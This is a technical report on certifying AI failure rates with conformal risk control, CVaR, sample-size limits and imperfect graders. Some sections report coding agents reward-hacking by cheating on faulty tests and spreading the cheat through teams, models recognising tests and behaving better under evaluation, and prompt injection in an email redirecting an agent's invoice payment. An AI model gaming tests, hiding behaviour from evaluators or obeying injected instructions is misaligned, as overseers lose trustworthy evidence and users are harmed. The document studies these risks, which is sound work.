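A high-probability guarantee puts no limit on the system's failure rate in the draws where the guarantee fails. At 95% confidence, the guarantee alone would allow a system that fails severely on every case in 5% of draws, for an average rate of about 5%. This zero-failure test does much better than this minimum, because a setting with a rate of three in a million would have only about a 0.01% chance of getting through 3.0 million cases without a severe failure. But a buyer who sees only "one in a million with 95% confidence" can't know which test produced that figure.

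### The first marginal guarantee for CVaR

Before 2025, the available CVaR certificates were high-probability bounds. Yeh and colleagues instead apply conformal risk control to the transformed loss introduced earlier, t + (L−t)₊/(1−β). They call the resulting bound "certain" because it has no δ, but it still holds only on average over calibration draws.

The number t must not depend on the calibration data. The transformed losses of the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, as the proof requires, when t is fixed beforehand. If the developer picks the t that makes the calibration losses look best, t fits those cases better than the new one.

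A system that fails totally in 10% of cases has a 90% CVaR of 1. With t fixed at 0, the transformed loss is ten times the ordinary loss, so its average over ten calibration cases has the correct expected value of 1. If the developer picks t after seeing those cases, the average becomes the CVaR of the sample, which is 0 if the system fails in none of the ten cases (a 35% chance) and 1 otherwise. The estimate is then 0.65 on average. Conformal risk control adds a cap that raises the estimate, but the proof no longer shows that it raises it enough. Yeh and colleagues therefore choose t on separate data, such as the training set.

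They tested the method on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network predicts the next 24 hourly prices, and a planner decides when to charge and discharge. The setting λ scales the whole plan, from 0 (no trading) to 1 (the full plan), and the loss is the money spent on electricity minus the money earned. On a profitable day, a larger λ makes the loss more negative, so the loss doesn't always rise with λ. The transformed loss also solves this problem. If t is at least 0, the loss on a profitable day never exceeds t, so the transformed loss stays at t for every λ.

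The average CVaR on test days was below the target in every configuration:

| Level β | Target 2 | Target 5 | Target 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| 95% | 1.6 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 99% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

With a target of 5, protecting further into the tail lowered a performance score combining profit, battery wear and spare capacity from 21.3 at the 90% level to 4.5 at the 99% level. Retraining the price model with the calibration step included raised the average score by 7% to 23%.

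Yeh and colleagues also conclude that the results are not very sensitive to t, because changing it by 10% or even 50% made little difference. This is weak evidence at the 90% and 95% levels, where the best t was at or near 0 and a percentage change barely moved it. When they raised t from 0 to 2, with a target of 2 at the 90% level, the score dropped from 8.6 to 0.7, so a badly chosen t can leave the battery almost idle.

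The guarantee also depends on a cap of 100λ on the daily loss, which the researchers took from the training and validation days. They split validation and test days at random, whereas a real operator calibrates on past days and trades on future ones.

### Control over a whole sequence

Chen and colleagues' 2026 online method doesn't assume exchangeability, and its guarantee involves no probability. For every possible sequence of T bounded losses, the CVaR of those losses is at most α + C/√T, where C is a constant.

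For a chatbot with a toxicity cutoff λ, where a higher cutoff is less cautious, each round works like this:

1. The system answers using the current λ, and the developer observes the loss R.
2. The developer computes c + (R−c)₊/(1−β), where c is a running estimate of the VaR. This is the transformed loss again, with c in the place of t.
3. If the result is above α, λ falls in proportion to the difference. If it is below α, λ rises in the same way.
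4. The developer updates c to roughly the value that would have given the lowest total so far, with a pull towards the middle of the range to keep it stable.

Because λ moves in proportion to each gap between the transformed loss and α, the sum of the gaps equals the total movement of λ divided by the step size. Once λ falls below its lowest value, the chatbot declines every request and the loss is zero, so λ can't drift far. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of the gaps is at most of order √T, so their average shrinks like 1/√T. The running estimate c also performs nearly as well as the best fixed value, so the average transformed loss can't be much below the CVaR of the sequence.

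The constant is large at high levels. With losses between 0 and 1 and the step size from the paper's experiments, the proof allows an excess of about 0.16 after 10,000 cases at the 85% level. At the 95% level, reducing the excess to 0.01 takes about 130 million cases. A service with ten million requests a day would handle that many in 13 days, but they only count if the loss on every request is known.

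The experimental results were much better than the proof requires. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, with Detoxify's scores again in place of human ratings. The target was an 85% CVaR of 0.1. In one version the mix of replies stayed the same, in another it became steadily more toxic, and in a third its toxicity also jumped suddenly. After the first 100 rounds, which they discarded, the CVaR settled near the target in all three.

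They compared this with a fixed cutoff, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples with their 2025 method. The fixed cutoff was so strict that its CVaR stayed well below the target even as the replies grew more toxic. The experiment therefore shows that the online method discards fewer good replies, but not that it prevented harm in a case where a fixed certificate failed.

A bound on the whole sequence still allows a bad stretch, because it doesn't depend on the order of the losses. If the 95% CVaR of one day's ten million losses is 0.36, as many as 180,000 of them can be total failures. At a steady rate of requests, those could be all the answers given over 26 minutes. The controller would normally react before the 26 minutes were up, since it becomes more conservative after each failure it observes, but it can't react to harm that nobody reports until the next day.

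Chen and colleagues' other experiment had similar but milder periods. Each day from 1991 to 2025, the controller chose how much of a portfolio to hold in US shares. The CVaR stayed close to the target on average, but its value over rolling 180-day windows rose during the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the turbulence after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The calmer years would have been little help to an investor who needed the money in 2008.

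### What counts as one case

A guarantee about "a case" also depends on what the developer counts as a case, for example a single step or a whole task. Suppose an AI agent fails totally in 0.1% of steps, a task takes 100 steps, and one failed step ruins the task. If the steps fail independently, about 9.5% of tasks fail (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

| Unit | Mean loss | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 | 0 | 0.02 |
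| One task of 100 steps | 0.095 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows describe the same agent. Its task failure rate would be higher than under independence, at 10%, if no task contained more than one failed step, but only 0.1% if every task with a failure failed at every step.

The unit also determines how much calibration data the developer effectively has. A log of 1,000 tasks might contain 100,000 steps. If none of the steps failed and they were independent, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.003% of steps fail. But steps in one task share the same instructions, files and earlier mistakes. If they tend to fail together, the log is closer to 1,000 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 0.3%. Counting whole tasks is the safe choice when the harm comes from a ruined task.

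### Failures that come together

The mean, VaR and CVaR depend only on the loss distribution of a single random case, so they can't be used to tell whether failures cluster. One service might fail on a random 1% of requests, while another works for 99 days and then fails on every request for a day. A request drawn at random from either has a 1% chance of failure, and every measure of its loss is the same for both. At ten million requests a day, the first service fails 100,000 times every day, and the second fails ten million times in a single day.

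Calibration can miss the second pattern. A developer who collects 1,000 cases on a single day has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, whereas 1,000 cases drawn independently over a long period would almost certainly include some. To measure the clustering, the developer can treat each day as one case and the share of that day's requests that fail as its loss. The 99% CVaR is then 0.01 for the steady service and 1 for the service with clustered failures, but each day of data now provides only one calibration case.

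AI agents that work together can produce clusters of failures without any outside cause. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, and instructed them not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

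Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. The cheating also clustered by problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem they received.

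A certificate calibrated on agents working alone would hold for them but be badly wrong for these teams. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work. But to certify the share of agents in a network that cheat, the developer must count each network as one case. Twelve networks contain about 3,000 agents, but with 12 cases conformal risk control can't certify a mean share below 1/13, or 7.7%, even if no agent cheats.

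It is uncertain how far this applies outside the laboratory. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real swarm of agents in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. It adds that the strength of the effect is unclear, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

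### New inputs and users who look for failures

δ accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration sample, so a smaller δ doesn't protect against new cases that come from a different source, as the clinical scans did in the CT study. Even a CVaR bound, which covers moderate shifts in the mix of cases, doesn't cover new kinds of input.

A certificate limits how common failures are among ordinary requests, but a user who wants the system to fail needs only one request that works. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a severe failure, someone who makes 5,000 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of causing at least one. They can then publish the prompt, and the failure rate will depend on how many people copy it.

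The developer can recalibrate on recent requests or use an online method such as Chen and colleagues', but both work only after some of the harm has happened.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. This breaks exchangeability, because the model's behaviour then depends on whether a case is a calibration case or a real one. If a model never fails on 1,000 test cases that it detects as tests but fails on 5% of real ones, conformal risk control can certify a mean loss of at most 0.001. More such test cases would only lower the certified figure.

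In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests reveal. Apollo, an outside evaluator quoted by the news site Transformer, concluded that because the model so often recognised tests, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" either way about its alignment. When a model recognises tests, the results can't rule out worse behaviour elsewhere, though recognition alone doesn't prove it.

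A certificate can still be useful if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose it recognises a share r of them and behaves perfectly on those, and the rest are representative of real use. Real use then corresponds to a subpopulation of mass 1−r within the tests. By the group bounds derived earlier, the mean loss in real use is at most α/(1−r) if the certificate bounds the mean test loss by α, and at most c if it bounds the CVaR at level r by c. With r = 0.9, a certified mean of 0.04 allows a mean loss of up to 0.4 in real use, while a certified 90% CVaR of 0.1 limits it to 0.1. Finding r is difficult because a model that hides its behaviour may also hide that it has recognised a test.

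Calibrating on real requests avoids the need to estimate r. The developer randomly samples requests the system has already answered and has people score the outputs, so nothing marks a calibration case while the model is working on it. This works better for toxic replies and missed polyps than for an agent that might delete a database, because every severe failure in the calibration data has happened to a real user.

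## How should the loss scale and tail level be set when severe failures matter most?

A buyer who mainly fears severe failures should first decide what rate of them they can tolerate, then look for a certificate that allows no more than that. This reverses the calculation in earlier sections, which started from a certificate and found how many severe failures it allows.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that setting the acceptable failure rate is a value judgement that a public authority should make before anyone tests the system. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They found no major AI regulation that sets such a limit.

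Suppose the authority sets the limit at one severe failure per 100,000 requests, with s = 0.9. At ten million requests a day, that limit still allows 100 severe failures daily.

### Working back from one in 100,000

Suppose a loss of s = 0.9 or more counts as a severe failure, and the severe-failure rate must be at most 0.00001. A certificate that the mean loss is at most α limits this rate to α/s, so α must be at most 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000009. A certificate that the β-quantile of the loss is at most q needs β = 0.99999 and q below 0.9. A certificate that CVaR at level β is at most c, with c below 0.9, limits the rate to (1−β)c/s, so (1−β)c must be at most 0.000009. Many pairs of β and c satisfy this.

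| Certificate | Limit | Highest loss that every case may share |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.000009 | 0.000009 |
| 99.9% CVaR | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 99.99% CVaR | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 99.998% CVaR | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 99.999% VaR | Just below 0.9 | Just below 0.9 |

All five certificates put the same limit on severe failures, but some limit mild failures much more strictly than others. System A, which loses 0.04 in every case and never fails severely, would fail the first two tests and pass the other three. A developer who cares only about severe failures should therefore avoid the certificates at the top of the table, where small errors use up almost all of the permitted loss.

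### The same sample limit for all three

Suppose a developer issues the certificate only if n test cases contain no failure of any kind. Using the same calculation as for the earlier rate of one in a million, 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 requires 0.99999ⁿ to be at most 5%, which takes 299,572 cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure.

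Choosing a different risk measure can't reduce this number, because a sample with no failures contains no losses to measure. The mean and CVaR certificates need slightly more cases, about 333,000, because their limits must also hold if every failure has a loss of 1, which means ruling out a failure rate of nine in a million.

Current tests are much smaller. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails on one prompt in 100,000 would complete that suite without a failure 97.9% of the time.

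The number of cases required rises quickly if the sample contains failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many runs are needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails in at most 5% of runs. The answer is 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. For a failure rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, the same calculation gives about 300,000, 474,000, 630,000 and 775,000 cases for zero to three failures.

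The developer has to choose the sample size in advance. Extending the test to 474,000 cases after seeing one failure in the first 300,000 gives a bad system two chances to pass, so a system at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer instead fixes the cause of the failure, the repaired system is a new one, and the earlier cases count only if there is some argument that the repair changed nothing else.

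These figures also assume independent cases. Test prompts often come in families built from one template, and a model tends to perform similarly across a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's rough correction reduces 300,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 88,000 independent prompts.

A 95% confidence level is also not always enough. Kaur derives the required evidence from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or half that, and considers deploying the system if it has the higher rate 100 times as bad as delaying it if it has the lower rate. The regulator should approve the system only if testing shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100, which takes 921,028 cases without a failure.

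### Raising the price of a severe failure

Assigning a larger loss to severe failures does not remove the sample limit, although it does make a given bound on the mean loss imply a tighter bound on how often they occur. If a severe failure has a loss of 10,000 and the developer certifies that the mean loss is at most 1, severe failures can occur in at most one case in 10,000.

But the cap B is now 10,000 as well. Conformal risk control, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, adds B/(n+1) to the calibration result, and this term alone exceeds the target of 1 unless n, the number of calibration cases, is at least 9,999. A yes-or-no loss with a target of 0.0001 needs the same number of cases. Raising the loss assigned to a severe failure tightens the limit on failures by a factor of 10,000 but raises the correction by the same factor, so the number of cases needed doesn't change. To certify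 a failure rate of one in 100,000 this way, the developer needs to set that loss to 100,000 and use at least 99,999 cases.

Those minimums are for a marginal guarantee, and 95% confidence takes about three times as many cases. They also leave no room for errors of any kind, so with 9,999 cases every calibration loss must be zero. With 19,999 cases, the losses can total at most 10,000, which is one severe failure or 10,000 small errors with a loss of 1 each. The loss assigned to a severe failure determines how many small errors count as much as one severe failure, but it provides no evidence about how often severe failures happen.

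### What can reduce the number of cases

Knowing where failures can occur can reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random testing with symbolic reasoning, which analyses a program's code to establish what it does on whole regions of inputs. If a developer can prove that 99% of cases are safe, the failure rate in the other 1% only has to be below one in 1,000. Showing this takes 2,995 failure-free test cases, all drawn from that 1%.

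Such proofs are rarely possible for the model itself. Levy and Perl note that exact verification becomes intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. But ordinary software around the model can sometimes provide the same guarantee. If an agent has no permission to delete data in 99% of its tasks, those tasks don't need to be tested for data deletion.

Another approach is to assume a shape for the distribution. Levy and Perl build their certificate on a method called RoMA, which slightly alters an input many times and records the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. RoMA then fits a normal curve to these scores to estimate how often they would cross a danger threshold, even if none of the sampled scores did.

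The assumption of normality matters a great deal here. Under a normal curve, one value in 100,000 is more than 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, up to 5.2% of values can be that high. Levy and Perl test for normality and acknowledge that it doesn't hold in every domain, but a few thousand scores provide little evidence about the shape of a tail that starts beyond all of them.

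Skilled attackers can also find problems faster than random prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign finds harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One campaign that finds nothing is then as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a harm rate of one in 1,000. However, a lab has to try the campaign on a model with a known flaw to know the 90% figure, and Kaur finds that almost no lab reports such a result. The campaign also tests only whether the flaw exists, not how often users will run into it.

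### Scales that end too early

The previous sections took the loss scale as given, but the scale may not capture the failures that matter. A toxicity score capped at 1 can give an insult the same score as instructions that get people killed. If annotators only say whether a reply is toxic, an average of 1 means that they all called it toxic, but it doesn't measure how much harm the reply did. The instructions may even score close to 0 if they are polite.

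Severity also depends on context. Chen and colleagues point out that a sentence with a score of 0.85 could be very toxic at work but acceptable in historical research.

Switching from the mean to CVaR doesn't help when mild and severe failures get the same score. If one chatbot insults 1% of its users and another gives 1% of its users lethal instructions, and each of these replies scores 1 while all others score 0, the two chatbots have the same mean, VaR and CVaR at every level. Rescaling the scores can't separate them either, because any function of the score gives equal scores equal values. People have to regrade the replies for harm.

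A wider loss scale makes the correction term a problem again. If an insult has a loss of 1 and lethal instructions have a loss of a million, certifying a mean loss of at most 1 takes at least 999,999 cases.

### Separate limits, weighted costs or several guarantees

A chatbot's owner might tolerate insults in one reply in 1,000 but lethal instructions in only one in 100,000. The owner could give each kind of failure its own yes-or-no loss and its own limit. The same test replies can be used to check both limits if someone grades every reply for both kinds of failure. To hold both limits with 95% confidence, the owner can allow each an error probability of 2.5%. That takes about 369,000 replies, with no lethal instructions in any of them and insults in at most about 330.

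Alternatively, the owner could use a single weighted loss, with a loss of 1 for an insult and 100 for lethal instructions, and limit its mean to 0.001. But a chatbot exactly at both tolerated rates would fail, because its weighted mean is 0.002. Raising the limit to 0.002 lets it pass, but also passes a chatbot that never insults anyone and gives lethal instructions twice as often as the owner tolerates. Unlike separate limits, a weighted loss lets good performance on one harm offset bad performance on another.

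Users sometimes want that trade. *Conformal Non-Coverage Risk Control (CNCRC)*, a 2026 method, applies cost-weighting to systems that output a list of possible answers, such as diagnoses. An ordinary guarantee limits how often the list omits the right answer and treats every omission alike. CNCRC instead weights the risk from omissions by their cost and limits that, while trying to keep the lists short enough to be useful. It builds the costs into the scores that decide which answers go on the list. In experiments it reliably met strict risk limits in adversarial settings and outperformed all the baselines on a large clinical benchmark.

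These results support weighting errors rather than treating them all alike, but they don't establish what the weights should be. *Conformal Risk Control for Ordinal Classification* (2024) studies two kinds of weighting, by the importance of the true class and by how far off the prediction is. It leaves open how to choose the weights and the risk limit for a given problem.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) compares using a single loss with setting separate limits for AI agents that use tools. For example, an agent might be paying an invoice when an email contains hidden instructions to use a different account. A field, such as an account number or a message body, has a loss of 1 if untrusted text changes it against the user's wishes and the system lets the change through. Targets, the fields that specify where an action goes, made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit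 on the average loss allows violations in about 8% of targets. On one benchmark with a 10% limit on the average, violations occurred in only 2.9% of fields, but the system let through every attacked target.

The researchers then tried four single losses, including risk-weighted ones, to keep target violations to 1%. Across six models, each loss either exceeded that limit, with violation rates as high as 21.2%, or let one model complete only 0.4% of its tasks. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of field kept violations at or below 0.3%, and the models completed 9% to 15% of their tasks. The detector in this comparison could read the attacker's text, which a real detector could not do.

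With a realistic detector, separate limits stopped every attack in the test, but the share of tasks completed fell from 35% without any defence to 10% when the system rejected suspicious calls, or to 25% when it restored the trusted values where it could.

Separate limits also need enough data on each kind. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 calibration fields for credentials such as passwords, far too few to certify a 1% limit. They pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified the group as a whole. If credentials were 5% of the group, a 1% limit on the group would allow violations in up to 20% of credentials.

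Rare classes cause the same difficulty in ordinary classification. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) reports tests on 15 datasets from areas such as fraud and disease. A guarantee over all cases together could hold even when the prediction sets included the correct label for under 1% of cases in the rare class. A separate guarantee for each class raised that share by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

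No list of failure kinds is complete. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures in about 5,000 sessions with coding agents into 538 kinds. Their method bounds the probability that the next session will reveal a new kind, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. The bound took 3,045 sessions on average to fall below 10%. Most coding errors are much less harmful than lethal instructions, but the number of kinds is a good reason to add a limit for "any other severe failure" to the limits for named kinds.

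The owner can also combine measures, for example a yes-or-no limit on lethal instructions with a CVaR limit on ordinary toxicity. The rarest failure then determines the sample size, and the milder limits need little or no extra data. But the system has to run at the most cautious setting any limit requires, so an unnecessary limit can make it less useful for everyone.

### Graders that miss severe failures

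All these certificates cover only the measured loss, which in the toxicity experiment of Chen and colleagues was a classifier's score. If a grader catches only half of severe failures, 300,000 cases that it marks as clean bound the true rate at two in 100,000. If it never detects one kind of failure, such as a politely worded recipe for poison, no number of cases can bound its rate.

The developer will find it hard to measure what share of severe failures a grader catches, because the test requires examples of severe failures. If a grader catches 20 out of 20 known failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 86% of failures like those. Undiscovered failures may be harder to recognise.

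False alarms matter less than missed failures. They make the certificate looser than necessary, but people can remove them by checking every case the grader flags. Missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among the far more numerous cases the grader passes.

In their coding-agent study, Li and colleagues state that an imperfect grader can be used safely only if every true failure has some chance of being checked against the correct label. They tried two ways of combining a grader with such checks. To reach the 10% bound, one reduced the number of correct labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. The other increased the number of correct labels needed to 3,297.

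For very rare failures, randomly checking the cases a grader passes doesn't reduce human labeling unless the developer knows something about what the grader misses. If people check 10% of those cases, they have only a 10% chance of finding any given failure the grader missed. The developer then needs about three million cases to certify a failure rate of one in 100,000, and people still have to label 300,000 of them.

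### Which guarantee suits which harm

The mean is the natural main guarantee for harms that add up and have a known price, such as refunds, wasted staff time or losses from fraud. It also supports decisions that depend on averages, which a quantile or a tail average can't replace. For example, Singh and colleagues calculate the highest price worth paying for a human expert to review an uncertain case by dividing the average saving per case by the share of cases sent, which is also an average. If expert review prevents errors worth $0.50 per case, averaged over all cases, and the system refers 10% of cases, a review is worth up to $5.

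A quantile or yes-or-no limit suits harms where a single occurrence is a disaster and nobody can sensibly say how much worse one disaster is than another. Examples include lethal instructions and the deletion of a hospital's records. Aviation uses the same kind of limit for critical failures.

A quantile limit also requires the least information from the loss scale, because it uses only the ranking of the outputs. Chen and colleagues note that the reward scores used to train chatbots show which reply people prefer, but not by how much. The mean and CVaR aren't reliable on such a scale. For example, cubing every loss leaves the ranking of outputs the same, but lowers the 95% CVaR of system C from 0.5 to 0.125 and that of system D only from 0.36 to about 0.21. By CVaR, D is safer than C before the change and riskier after it, while their order by VaR stays the same.

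The weakness of a yes-or-no limit is its sharp cutoff at s. If s is 90%, missing 90% of a polyp counts as a severe failure but missing 89% doesn't. For harms that come in degrees, such as missed tissue or an error in a drug dose, CVaR is the better main guarantee. Chen and colleagues prefer it for chatbots, where most replies are normal and the bad ones barely change the mean. CVaR is also the best choice when the main worry is that failures fall on an unidentified group.

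The developer can set the CVaR level from the size of the smallest group they want to protect. To keep the average loss at or below 0.2 in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, they certify that the 99% CVaR is at most 0.2. If a severe failure has a loss of at least 0.9, this still allows severe failures in up to 0.01 × 0.2/0.9 = 0.22% of cases, or about 22,000 of ten million daily requests.

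Raising the level can bring that number down, but it takes many more calibration cases. A 99.999% CVaR of 0.2 would take about 1.5 million cases with practically no loss on any of them. It takes fewer cases to keep the 99% CVaR for the groups and add a limit of one in 100,000 on severe failures, with each case counted simply as severe or not. That limit takes about 300,000 cases and allows small errors in all of them.
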